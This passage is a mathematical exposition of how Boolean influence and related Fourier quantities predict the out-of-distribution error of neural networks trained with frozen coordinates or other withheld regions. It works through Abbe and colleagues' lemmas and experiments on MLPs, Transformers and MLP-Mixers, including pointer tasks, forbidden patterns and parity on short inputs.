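In majority, x₁ and x₁x₂x₃ have weights 1/2 and −1/2, and the squares again sum to 1/2.

The definitions agree because both equal the average of f₁² in the split f = f₀ + xₖf₁, where f₁ is half the difference between the outputs at xₖ = +1 and xₖ = −1. For outputs of ±1, this average is the probability that flipping xₖ changes the output. By Parseval's identity, it is also the sum of the squared weights of f₁, and the weights of f₁ are the weights of f on the monomials containing xₖ.

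For targets with other output values, O'Donnell defines influence as the average of f₁², which is no longer a probability. Suppose four voters decide by majority and a tie gives 0. Flipping one vote changes the output 3/4 of the time, but only between 0 and +1 or between 0 and −1. At those inputs f₁ is ±1/2, so the influence is 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16.

The table gives the influence of one relevant coordinate for several targets with values ±1.

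| Target | Influence of one relevant coordinate |
|---|---|
| A single coordinate, or any parity | 1 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.5 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.375 |
| Majority of 101 | about 0.08 |
| AND of 20 bits | 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.000002 |

O'Donnell proves that if a ±1-valued function has degree m, each coordinate's influence is either zero or at least 2¹⁻ᵐ. The AND of 20 bits has degree 20, and each of its coordinates has influence 2⁻¹⁹, the smallest nonzero value possible at that degree.

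### The error of the frozen function

In their 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues prove that the full-cube error of the frozen function is exactly the influence of the frozen coordinate. Let F be the frozen function, f₀ + f₁. Then

f − F = (f₀ + xₖf₁) − (f₀ + f₁) = −(1 − xₖ)f₁

The factor (1 − xₖ)² is 0 on the seen half of the cube and 4 on the unseen half, so its average is 2. Since f₁ doesn't involve xₖ, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and

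full-cube error = ½ · 2 · average of f₁² = Infₖ(f)

The paper's own proof compares the weights of the target and the frozen function. If the target has weight w on a monomial that contains xₖ, the frozen function has no weight on that monomial and an extra w on the same monomial without xₖ. Each difference contributes w² to the mean squared error, and the factor of ½ in the full-cube error cancels this doubling.

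The mean squared error over the unseen region alone is 4 Infₖ(f), the form Abbe and colleagues (2024) use. For a ±1-valued target, the influence is also the share of unseen inputs on which the frozen function is wrong. These results match the earlier calculation for the majority of three. Freezing xₖ at −1 instead of +1 would give the same errors, since only the sign of the difference changes.

The lemma is about two functions, so it doesn't depend on any network or training method. It predicts a network's test error only if the network has learned the frozen function.

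### The error of any other interpolator

The same calculation works for every interpolator g. Split it as g = g₀ + xₖg₁. Because g equals f whenever xₖ = +1, we have g₀ + g₁ = f₀ + f₁, and therefore g₀ − f₀ = f₁ − g₁. Substituting this gives

f − g = −(1 − xₖ)(f₁ − g₁)

and, by the same averaging,

full-cube error = average of (f₁ − g₁)² = Σ (f̂(T) − ĝ(T))², summed over the sets T that contain k

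The weights on monomials without xₖ don't appear, because a perfect fit on the seen region already determines their errors. If g ignores xₖ, every ĝ(T) in the sum is zero, and the error equals the influence. Abbe and colleagues derive the special case of a linear network, where the sum has only one term.

Suppose g keeps a fraction α of the target's weight on each monomial containing xₖ and moves the rest to that monomial's partner. Then g₁ = αf₁, and the error is (1 − α)² Infₖ(f). The causal Transformer described earlier, which had a leakage of 0.55 on x₀x₁ with x₀ frozen, would have a full-cube error of about 0.2, although the influence is 1.

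Leakage of this kind reduces the error whenever α is between 0 and 1. But the training data determine only the total weight of each pair, so a network can't use them to confine its leakage to the right monomials. It may also put weight on monomials containing xₖ that have no weight in the target.

### A pointer example with four bits

Abbe and colleagues illustrate the lemma with the four-coordinate switch function, whose output is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1:

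f = (x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃x₄)/2

With x₂ frozen at +1, the frozen function is

F = (x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₃x₄)/2

Only x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ contain x₂, and each has weight 1/2, so the influence is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Checking the unseen inputs gives the same answer. If x₁ = −1, the output doesn't depend on x₂ and F is right. If x₁ = +1, the target is −x₃ but F outputs x₃, so F is wrong on half of the unseen inputs.

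They compare this with the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. When two weights must have a fixed sum, their squares add up to the least if the weights are equal. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore splits the weight of every pair evenly between the monomial with x₂ and the one without it:

g = (x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄)/4

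This equals F · (1 + x₂)/2, so it outputs 0 on every unseen input. Its weights on the four monomials containing x₂ each differ from the target's by 1/4, and the error is 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4.

The minimum-norm interpolator has half the error of the frozen function, even though it outputs 0 everywhere on the unseen region and the frozen function is right on half of that region. The minimum-norm error is 1/4 for every ±1-valued target, so it is lower than the frozen function's error when the influence is above 1/4 and higher when the influence is below 1/4.

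The paper contains a slip at this point. It writes a general interpolator as

F · (1 + x₂)/2 + r · (1 − x₂)/2

where r determines the outputs on the unseen region, and says that r = 0 gives the low-degree solution. In fact r = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator, and r = F gives the low-degree one. The two error values in the paper are correct.

Abbe and colleagues also note that the target may have a shorter description than the frozen function. The target takes the parity of whichever window x₁ selects, while the frozen function outputs a single bit for one window and a parity for the other. A learner biased toward short descriptions might recover the target and make no errors. They leave this to future work.

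### Spreading the same share over every pair

The frozen function and the minimum-norm interpolator are two points on a line of interpolators. Suppose that a network puts a share b of every weight of F on the monomial with xₖ, and leaves 1 − b on the one without it:

g = (1 − b)F + b xₖF

On the unseen region, this function outputs (1 − 2b)F. Here g₁ = bF, so the error is the average of (f₁ − bF)². For a target with values ±1, F² is always 1. The product f₀f₁ is always 0, because at each setting of the other coordinates xₖ either decides the output or has no effect. The average of f₁F is therefore the average of f₁², which is the influence I, and

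full-cube error = I − 2bI + b²

The table shows the error for several values of b.

| Influence I | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.938 |
| 0.1875 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.563 | 0.25 | 0 |

The error can thus be smaller or larger than the influence. As b rises from zero, the error falls to I(1 − I) at b = I, then rises and passes the influence at b = 2I. When the influence is small, a little dependence on xₖ is enough to make the network worse than one that ignores xₖ.

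At b = 2I, the error equals the influence even though the network uses xₖ. For example, with an influence of 0.1875, this happens at b = 0.375. A test error that matches the influence therefore does not prove that a network ignores the frozen coordinate. Proving that requires measuring the learned weights or comparing the network's outputs before and after flipping xₖ.

### What the prediction assumes

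Predicting a network's error from the influence relies on four premises: the network fits the seen half perfectly, it ignores the frozen coordinate, test inputs are uniform over the cube, and the error is half the mean squared error. The formulas above cover the case where the second premise fails and the network uses the frozen coordinate. Any of the other three can fail on its own.

Suppose the network ignores xₖ but doesn't fit perfectly, so that it outputs F + e, where e is its error on the seen region. Its full-cube error is

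Infₖ(f) + ½ · average of e² + average of f₁e

The last term can be negative. For the majority of three with voter 1 frozen, a network that outputs 90% of the correct value on every training input has a full-cube error of 0.5 + 0.005 − 0.05 = 0.455, which is lower than if it had finished training. The absolute value of the last term is at most √(Infₖ(f) · average of e²). With an influence of 0.1875 and half the mean squared error on the seen region equal to 0.01, the full-cube error could range from about 0.14 to 0.26. Abbe and colleagues generally trained until the error on the seen region was of order 0.01 or less, so small gaps between error and influence in their results are hard to interpret.

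If xₖ = −1 occurs at rate q in the test and the other coordinates remain uniform, the error of the frozen function is 2q · Infₖ(f). For the majority of three, it is 0.1 at q = 0.1, 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. (The last value is half the unseen error of 2, because this convention keeps the factor of ½.)

If the other coordinates aren't uniform either, the average of f₁² over the test inputs with xₖ = −1 replaces the influence in this formula. In the majority example, if voters 2 and 3 always agree at test time, the error is zero. If they always disagree, it is 2q, twice the error under uniform votes.

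The difference can be far larger. With one bit of a 20-bit AND frozen at 1, a network that ignores that bit would score almost perfectly on uniform test inputs, because the other 19 bits are almost never all 1. If the test always set those 19 bits to 1, the same network would be wrong whenever the frozen bit was 0. Zhou and colleagues' Transformer succeeded on this harder kind of AND test.

The result also depends on how error is measured. If error is the share of wrong answers over the whole cube, the frozen function's error on a ±1-valued target is half the influence. Cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, has no fixed relation to the influence, because the loss on a wrong prediction grows without limit as the prediction becomes more confident. Abbe and colleagues don't expect the preference for low degree to depend on squared loss, but squared loss makes the connection to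 influence explicit.

### Tests on eleven-bit pointer tasks

Pointer tasks are convenient for testing the prediction because their influences are easy to calculate. Abbe and colleagues used three pointer bits followed by eight other bits, which were read in windows of three. The label was the majority vote of the selected window, or 0 for a tie. The windows starting at coordinates 10 and 11 had only two bits and one bit, respectively.

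Each window is selected with probability 1/8, so a bit's influence is one-eighth of the sum of its influences in the windows that contain it. A bit has influence 1/2 in a window of three, 1/4 in a window of two (since tied votes give 0) and 1 in a window of one. Coordinate 11 belongs to one window of each length, so its influence is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1)/8 = 0.21875.

| Frozen coordinate | Windows containing it | Influence |
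|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 3, one of them shortened | 0.15625 |
| 11 | 3, two of them shortened | 0.21875 |

They froze each of these coordinates in turn, trained three kinds of network, and measured the error over the whole cube. The networks were an MLP with four hidden layers, a 12-layer decoder-only Transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which resembles a Transformer but uses small MLPs instead of attention to combine information across positions. They trained all three with stochastic gradient descent in batches of 64 and averaged each experiment over 40 runs.

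The influence approximated the errors of the MLP and the Transformer well. The Mixer's errors followed the same trend across coordinates, but with an offset.

Matching errors alone don't show that a network ignores the frozen coordinate, so the learned weights are important additional evidence. The target has weight 0.1875 on x₆, which moves to the constant when x₆ is frozen. The MLP and the Transformer put most of their weight on monomials without x₆, as the low-degree rule predicts, but the Mixer learned the constant and x₆ to about the same extent.

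In this pair of monomials, the Mixer's even split brings it closer to the target, which has all of the weight on x₆. The harm comes from pairs in which the target has no weight on the monomial containing x₆. If the Mixer put a share b of every weight on the monomial with the frozen coordinate, its error would be

(1 − 2b) · influence + 0.9375b²

The factor 0.9375 is the mean square of the labels, which is slightly below 1 because of the ties. For a fixed b below 0.5, this error increases with the influence, but less steeply and with an added constant, which is one way to get a trend with an offset. At b = 0.5, the trend would disappear, and the error would be about 0.23 whichever coordinate was frozen.

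The Mixer's offset also depended on the experiment. In another set of eleven-bit tasks, Abbe and colleagues made windows that ran past the last bit wrap around to the first bit after the pointer, so every window had its full length. They trained with Adam, varied the window length, and used either majority or parity as the label. All three networks had errors close to the influence. Because both the optimizer and the handling of the last windows had changed, we can't tell which change removed the offset.

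The MLP and Mixer results on a parity of four bits are less informative than the rest of that experiment, because neither model fully learned the training function. Their errors on the seen region remained between 0.05 and 0.10. The influence here is 0.5, and a residual error of 0.10 could shift the full-cube error by about 0.3 in either direction through the last term of the formula for an imperfect fit, so a match with the influence could partly be a coincidence.

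### Twenty bits, and the Mixer's larger errors

When every window has its full length, all non-pointer bits have the same influence. With p pointer bits, this influence is the sum of the label rule's influences over the positions in the window, divided by 2ᵖ. For parity over w bits, it is w/2ᵖ, which grows with the window. For the minimum of w bits, flipping a bit changes the label only if all the other bits in the window are +1, so the influence is w/2ᵖ⁺ʷ⁻¹, which falls as the window grows beyond two bits.

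Abbe and colleagues tested four such tasks with four pointer bits and 16 others. They trained with Adam in batches of 1,024 and averaged 20 runs. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. The last column is calculated and shows the share b that would produce the Mixer's average error if the Mixer fitted perfectly and split every weight in the same proportion.

| Label rule | Window | Influence | MLP | Transformer | MLP-Mixer | Mixer's implied b |
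|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.062 ± 0.004 | 0.068 ± 0.006 | 0.118 ± 0.016 | 0.31 |
| Parity | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.206 ± 0.004 | 0.198 ± 0.015 | 0.329 ± 0.017 | 0.61 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.09375 | 0.099 ± 0.004 | 0.095 ± 0.001 | 0.194 ± 0.022 | 0.42 |
| Majority | 4 | 0.046875 | 0.051 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.094 ± 0.019 | 0.36 |

The Transformer's average error was within about 0.01 of the influence on every task. The MLP's was too, except on parity, where it was about 10% above the influence and the confidence interval excludes the predicted value. Parity is the hardest of these functions to fit, so remaining error on the seen region is a plausible cause of the gap.

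The Mixer's error was between 1.75 and just over 2 times the influence. For the minimum and the two majority tasks, the b formula gives a reasonable account. The implied shares are between 0.31 and 0.42, so the Mixer would still prefer the lower-degree monomial in each pair, but only moderately. At such small influences, this is enough to raise the error well above that of a network that ignores the frozen bit. (For the majority of four, the calculation replaces b² with 0.625b², because 3/8 of the labels are ties.)

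An equal share for every pair is less plausible on parity, because the implied b of 0.61 would mean that the Mixer preferred the higher-degree monomials, a surprising reversal. An even split, with outputs of 0 on the whole unseen region, would give an error of 0.25, well below the observed 0.329.

Uneven shares could explain the difference. If b varies between pairs or between runs, and the variation is unrelated to the target's weights, its variance adds to the error. An average share of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.28 would give about 0.329. An imperfect fit could also contribute. The error alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because different sets of weights can give the same total.

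### Targets without a pointer

A network might exploit the label rule that all windows of a pointer task share. Abbe and colleagues therefore also tried two targets without such a rule, averaging 20 runs for each. The first has eleven coordinates:

x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₃x₄ + … + 10x₁₀x₁₁

The target function's outputs aren't limited to ±1, so its influences can be large. x₁ appears only in the term x₁x₂ and has influence 1, while x₁₀ has influence 9² + 10² = 181. The MLP and the Transformer again had errors close to the influence, while the Mixer's errors were offset from it.

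On this target, the same leakage can raise the error for one frozen coordinate and lower it for another. If a network put a tenth of every weight on the monomial with the frozen coordinate, the error would be about 4.7 instead of 1 with x₁ frozen, and about 149 instead of 181 with x₁₀ frozen. The error rises for x₁ because most of the leaked weight belongs to monomials that do not contain x₁. It falls for x₁₀ because nearly half of the squared weight is on monomials that contain x₁₀.

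The other target is a staircase function on 14 bits, in which each monomial adds one coordinate to the previous one:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

The influence of xₖ is the number of monomials that contain it, which is 15 − k, so it falls from 14 for x₁ to 1 for x₁₄. The MLP's error was very close to the influence. The Transformer and the Mixer deviated from it this time, but both still followed the general trend.

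With x₈ frozen, the learned weights favored low-degree monomials less strongly in the Transformer and the Mixer than in the MLP. The influence here is 7. If every pair had the same share b, the error would be 16b² − 16b + 7. At b = 0.1 this is 5.56, which is below the influence, so the size and even the direction of an offset depend on the target as well as the network.

The Transformer's deviation has at least two possible explanations. First, the staircase depends on all 14 coordinates, and a lack of irrelevant coordinates also weakened the low-degree preference in one of the 2024 experiments by Abbe and colleagues. Second, the 2022 Transformer was decoder-only, whereas the main 2024 experiments used an encoder. Neither explanation is sufficient by itself, because the same decoder-only design matched the influence for the sum of products, which also depends on all of its coordinates.

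### Linear regression and the effect of depth

Linear regression is a simple case in which the influence usually gives the wrong test error. Suppose the target is a constant c plus a weighted sum of coordinates, and the frozen coordinate has weight a. The influence of that coordinate is a², but the training data determine only the sum c + a.

Regression splits this sum evenly if the constant and the weight on xₖ both start near zero, because their gradients are equal. The formula for a general interpolator then gives

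full-cube error = (a − (c + a)/2)² = (c − a)²/4

Abbe and colleagues prove this for gradient descent with random starting values. If the starting constant and weight are independent, with the same mean and a variance of σ², they add σ²/2 to the expected error. A further term disappears as training continues.

The error equals the influence if c = −a, because the frozen function then has no constant to divide. If c = 0, the error is a quarter of the influence. The error can also be far larger than the influence. With c = 10 and a = 1, for example, the error is 20.25 and the influence is 1.

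To see what happens in deeper networks, they used the target

f = 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … − 11x₁₀ + 12x₁₁

The table compares the regression formula with the influence for five of its coordinates.

| Frozen coordinate | Weight | Influence | Error of linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | −3 | 9 | 4 |
| x₃ | 4 | 16 | 2.25 |
| x₁₀ | −11 | 121 | 36 |
| x₁₁ | 12 | 144 | 30.25 |

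The regression errors depend on the sign of the weight as well as its size. Freezing x₂ gives a larger error than freezing x₃, although x₃ has the larger influence, because the constant 1 is further from −3 than from 4.

Abbe and colleagues then trained fully connected linear networks with hidden layers of 256 units. These networks can still compute only linear functions, but their errors moved toward the influence as the number of layers increased. The researchers' informal explanation is that a network with L layers can store the sum c + a in L + 1 places: the bias term of each layer and the weight on the frozen coordinate. With more places available, the weight on the frozen coordinate is likely to hold less of the sum.

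If the sum were divided equally among all the places, the network would give x₁₁ a weight of 13/(L + 1). The error with x₁₁ frozen would then be 30.25 for one layer, about 77 for three and about 108 for seven, and would approach the influence of 144 as depth increased. Real networks needn't divide the sum equally, so these numbers are illustrations, not predictions of the measured errors.

The error also approached the influence as the starting values were made smaller. In a three-layer network, Abbe and colleagues drew each layer's starting weights and biases uniformly between −N⁻ᵅ and N⁻ᵅ, where N is the number of inputs to that layer, and raised α from 0.5 to 2.5. For a layer with 256 inputs, this reduces the range from ±1/16 to about ±0.000001. They later prove that, for two kinds of linear network, the unseen error approaches 4 Infₖ(f) as the starting values shrink.

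For this target, every influence is larger than the corresponding regression error. Adding layers or reducing the starting values makes the influence a better predictor of the test error, but it therefore also increases the test error.

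## Several frozen coordinates and other withheld regions

The Boolean influence gives the test error of a network that ignores one frozen coordinate. If training leaves out a different region, the minimum-degree interpolator changes, and its error depends on different monomials. In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues identify this interpolator for several regions but mostly don't work out its error. The algebra is short, and for three kinds of region the error again depends on the target's squared weight on certain monomials. As with the influence, these formulas give a network's error only if the network has learned the minimum-degree interpolator.

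### More than one frozen coordinate

Suppose every coordinate in a set S keeps a fixed value throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then the target with all of those coordinates set to their training values, which is again a frozen function, F. Let f̄ be the part of the target's expansion that contains no coordinate from S, and write

f − F = (f − f̄) − (F − f̄)

The first bracket contains only monomials that meet S, meaning that they include at least one of its coordinates. The second contains only monomials that avoid S. The two brackets share no monomials, so Parseval's identity gives

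full-cube error = ½ · W + ½ · average of (F − f̄)²

where W is the target's total squared weight on monomials that meet S. The first term depends only on which coordinates are frozen, and the second also depends on their values.

For the majority of three with voters 1 and 2 frozen, S = {1, 2}. The monomials x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ each contain a frozen variable, so W = 3/4, and f̄ = x₃/2.

- If both voters always vote +1, F is the constant 1. The average of (1 − x₃/2)² is 5/4, so the error is 1.
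- If voter 1 always votes +1 and voter 2 always votes −1, F is x₃. The average of (x₃/2)² is 1/4, so the error is 1/2.

The split vote does less damage because it lets voter 3 decide the outcome, and voter 3 is on the winning side in three-quarters of all votes.

If all combinations of frozen values are equally likely, the second term also averages W/2, because F then ranges over the same values as f does when the coordinates in S vary. The average error is therefore W, or 3/4 for these two voters. With a single frozen coordinate, both terms always equal half the influence, so the error is the same whichever value is frozen.

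In the theory of Boolean functions, W is called the influence of a set of coordinates. Biswas and Sarkar (2021) define this influence in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* and prove that it equals the sum W. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (2026) uses the same quantity to test whether a function is a junta, meaning that it depends on only a few coordinates. If the coordinates outside a candidate set have little influence as a group, the function is close to one that does not depend on them.

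Biswas and Sarkar also found four older definitions. One is always half of W. The other three equal W for a single coordinate but generally differ from it for larger sets. Three of the four describe the errors of the frozen function on a ±1-valued target. The table gives the values for voters 1 and 2 in the majority of three.

| Definition of a set's influence | Value | Meaning for the frozen function |
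|---|---|---|
| Squared weight on monomials that meet the set | 3/4 | Full-cube error, averaged over the frozen values |
| Chance that redrawing the set's coordinates at random changes the output | 3/8 | Share of the cube it gets wrong, averaged in the same way |
| Chance that flipping all of the set's coordinates at once changes the output | 1/2 | Share of wrong answers if the test flips every frozen coordinate, averaged in the same way |
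| Chance that the other coordinates leave the output undecided | 1 | Share of settings of the other coordinates at which it makes at least one mistake |

Biswas and Sarkar reject the third definition as a measure of influence because it can be zero for coordinates that matter. For example, flipping both bits in the parity x₁x₂ leaves its value unchanged. For the same reason, a network that trained with both bits frozen at +1 and learned the constant 1 would pass a test in which both are −1, although it is wrong whenever the bits differ.

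They also prove that the influence of a set never falls when the set grows. Freezing more coordinates therefore can't reduce the error on average, but it can for particular frozen values. One example is a target on three coordinates that outputs −1 at (+1, +1, −1) and +1 everywhere else. With the first two coordinates frozen at +1, the frozen function is x₃, which is wrong on three of the eight inputs, for an error of 3/4. If x₃ is also frozen at +1, the training data no longer includes the input where the target is −1, so the network learns the constant 1 and the error falls to 1/4.

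The error is at least W/2, and W is positive whenever the target depends on a frozen coordinate. This bound quantifies a result of Chen and colleagues, who model training on small problems and testing on large ones by freezing all coordinates after the first N₀ at +1. They prove that the minimum-degree interpolator fails on the larger problems if the target depends on any frozen coordinate.

### One forbidden pattern

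Now suppose that m coordinates each take both values in training but are never all −1 together. The polynomial

v = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)⋯(xₘ − 1)

is zero on the whole seen region and equals 2ᵐ or −2ᵐ on the unseen region. Its highest-degree term is x₁x₂⋯xₘ. Collect the target's monomials that contain all m of these coordinates, take out the common factor x₁x₂⋯xₘ, and call what remains h. Abbe and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree interpolator replaces this product by lower-degree terms wherever it occurs, which amounts to subtracting vh from the target. The squared error on the unseen region is therefore 4ᵐh². Since h doesn't involve the m coordinates, its mean square is the same there as over the whole cube, and

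unseen error = 4ᵐ · (squared weight on monomials that contain all m coordinates)

For the two-bit parity x₀x₁, the unseen error is 16 · 1 = 16, which matches the squared error of an output of −3 where the target is +1. For the majority of three with voters 1 and 2 never both −1 in training, only the term x₁x₂x₃ contains both x₁ and x₂, so the unseen error is 16 · 1/4 = 4.

This sum also has precedents. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) calls it high-order influence and defines it as the mean square of a repeated discrete derivative, taken once in each coordinate of the set. It is also the fourth of the older definitions. Biswas and Sarkar attribute it to Tal and call it a "pseudo-influence" because it lacks properties one would expect of an influence. For example, the pair x₁ and x₂ scores zero on the target x₁ + x₂, even though the target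 depends on both. But zero is the right prediction for a forbidden pattern, because the effect of each coordinate is visible separately in training and the minimum-degree interpolator is the target itself.

A frozen function takes only values that the target takes, so its unseen error is at most 4 for a ±1-valued target. The error has no such limit with a forbidden pattern. The table shows this for a parity of m bits when only the pattern of all −1s is missing.

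| m | Share of cube withheld | Correct output | Interpolator's output | Unseen error | Full-cube error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | −3 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | −1 | 7 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 | −15 | 256 | 8 |

More training data can therefore increase the error. If x₀ is frozen at +1 and the target is x₀x₁, the network learns x₁ and has a full-cube error of 1. Adding every input with x₀ = −1 and x₁ = +1 leaves only one combination of x₀ and x₁ missing, but the squared error rises to 2 because the remaining mistakes are larger. The share of inputs whose output has the wrong sign falls from a half to a quarter, so a user who reads only the sign would see an improvement.

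### A target with cyclic symmetry

Abbe and colleagues tested a forbidden pattern of three bits on a target that they call f₃, the sum of all 15 products of three neighboring coordinates when 15 coordinates stand in a circle:

x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁

The first three coordinates are never all −1 in training. Only the first product contains all three, with weight 1, so the formula predicts an error of 64 on the unseen region. Since an eighth of the cube is unseen, the mean squared error over the whole cube should be 8. The encoder Transformer's measured error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over ten runs. The paper doesn't state the region for this average, but the number fits the whole cube and is far from 64. The learned weights also match the prediction: the weight on x₀x₁x₂ is near zero, and the lower-degree terms take its place.

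The purpose of the experiment was to see whether networks would favor a symmetric function. Moving every coordinate one place around the circle leaves f₃ unchanged but alters the minimum-degree interpolator, and the Transformer learned the interpolator anyway. Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss:

average of (g(x) − g(πx))²

Here g is the network's function, x is a random input and π is a random reordering of x's coordinates. The penalty needs no labels, so x can come from the unseen region. Adding the penalty reduced the error from 8.14 to 0.95, and the network recovered most of the weight on x₀x₁x₂. An interpolator that output 0 on every unseen input would have an error of 1.875, so the improvement doesn't come only from avoiding extreme outputs.

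It is less clear what the penalty rewarded, because it drew π from all reorderings of the 15 coordinates, while f₃ is symmetric only under those that preserve the circle. A random reordering nearly always sends a product of three neighbors to a product of three coordinates that aren't neighbors. The penalty on f₃ itself is therefore about 29, far from zero, compared with about 38 on the minimum-degree interpolator.

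The interpolator incurs a larger penalty mainly because it has more squared weight on monomials other than the constant. The penalty is roughly twice that weight, which is 15 for f₃ and 20 for the interpolator, since the interpolator replaces one product with six other monomials and a constant. An ordinary penalty on total squared weight would rank the two functions in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that an extra term in the loss can counteract the preference for low degree, but it doesn't show that the network benefited from the symmetry of the target. A penalty restricted to rotations of the circle would test that directly, because f₃ would incur no penalty.

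### A product that never changes

The parity constraint withholds every input on which the product of the coordinates in a set P is −1. The product is always +1 in training, so multiplying a monomial by it doesn't change the monomial's value there. Each monomial therefore has a partner with the same value on every training input, formed by removing the coordinates in P that it contains and adding the ones it lacks. For example, if P = {1, 2, 3}, the partner of x₁x₂x₄ is x₃x₄.

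If P has an odd number of members, one monomial in each pair contains more than half of P and has the higher degree. The minimum-degree interpolator moves all of its weight to the partner. On the unseen region the two monomials have opposite signs, so moving a weight w changes the output by 2w, up to sign, and

unseen error = 4 · (squared weight on monomials that contain more than half of P)

The full-cube error is a quarter of this, because the constraint withholds half the cube. When P has a single member, the constraint is a frozen coordinate and the sum is its influence. For f₁, the 15-bit target x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₀x₂, every monomial contains two of the three constrained coordinates, and the formula gives 4 · (1 + 1.5625 + 2.25) = 19.25.

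When the number of coordinates is even, monomials that agree in training can have the same degree. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in training and the target is x₁. The monomials x₁ and x₂ have the same degree, so the interpolator splits the weight equally between them and learns (x₁ + x₂)/2. It outputs 0 whenever the two coordinates differ, so its unseen error is 1. This is a simple example of a familiar problem, where a relevant feature is perfectly correlated with an irrelevant one in training.

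The next table compares the four kinds of withheld region on the majority of three. It lists the interpolator's outputs in the same order as the unseen inputs.

| Unseen inputs | Minimum-degree interpolator | Its outputs there | Unseen error | Full-cube error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −++, −+−, −−+, −−− | (1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)/2 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| −−+, −−− | (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2 | 1, −3 | 4 | 1/2 |
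| −++, +−+, ++−, −−− | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| −−+, −+−, +−−, −−− | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

Three of these regions each contain half of the cube, but their errors differ by a factor of four. The parity constraint is the hardest to notice in the data and causes the smallest error.

### Parity on short inputs

The last row of that table limits the number of −1s, the Boolean stand-in for length. For this region Abbe and colleagues do derive an error, at least for parity. Let the target be the product of k coordinates, and let training include only inputs with at most r entries of −1, where r is less than k. Their minimum-degree interpolator is a sum of products of factors (xᵢ − 1), taken over all groups of up to r of the k coordinates. At an input with s entries of −1 among the k, a group of i coordinates contributes (−2)ⁱ if all of them are −1, and zero otherwise.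 The output is therefore

1 − 2s + 4·C(s, 2) − … + (−2)ʳ·C(s, r)

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from s. If s is at most r, this is the complete binomial expansion of (1 − 2)ˢ, which is the correct parity. For larger s, the expansion stops too early.

With k = 5 and r = 2, the outputs are:

| Number of −1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
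| Parity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Interpolator | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

Abbe and colleagues bound the mean squared error over the cube from below using only the constant term. Multiplying out the brackets gives a constant term of size C(k − 1, r), while the parity has none, so the error exceeds C(k − 1, r)² by Parseval's identity. The last line of the published proof has r + 1 where it should have r. For k = 5 and r = 2, the bound is 36 and the actual error in the table is 92. With 20 bits and at most five −1s in training, the bound is about 135 million.

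These numbers measure the size of the outputs, but a classifier would use only their sign. When an input has s > r entries of −1, the interpolator's output has the same sign as the parity of inputs with exactly r such entries. A classifier would therefore give all these inputs the same answer, which is correct for every second value of s. This is consistent with the result of Anil and colleagues, whose language models did no better than guessing on strings with more 1s than the training strings had. The support is weak because many other kinds of failure would also reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

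In a more direct test, Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP on the parity of 15 bits with limits from 6 to 10. As the limit fell, the network put less weight on the full parity and more on low-degree monomials, as the rule predicts.

Their Degree-Curriculum algorithm makes use of this effect. It first trains on inputs with few −1s and raises the limit on −1s each time the loss falls below a threshold. At each stage, the low-degree substitute already contains many of the monomials that the next stage builds on. An MLP trained this way learned the parity of 30 bits, which the same network failed to learn with ordinary training, even on 100,000 examples. The curriculum eventually includes inputs with any number of −1s, so no region remains unseen.

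### Inputs with more than two values

All of these formulas rely on the square of +1 or −1 being 1. If a coordinate can also be 0, then x² is neither constant nor equal to x, and the product of two different monomials no longer always averages to zero. Pushkin and colleagues studied whether the preference for low degree survives this change. That depends on the activation function, the target and how the values enter the model.

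In their simplest counterexample, the target is the constant 1 and x₁ is frozen at 1 during training. On the Boolean cube, x₁ has zero influence, so the rule predicts no error. But when the other coordinates take at least three values, a random-feature model with the activation (1 + z)² converges to 0.6 + 0.4x₁ as first its width and then the number of coordinates grow. If x₁ varies over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 at test time, this function has a mean squared error of 0.48, even though the target does not depend on x₁.

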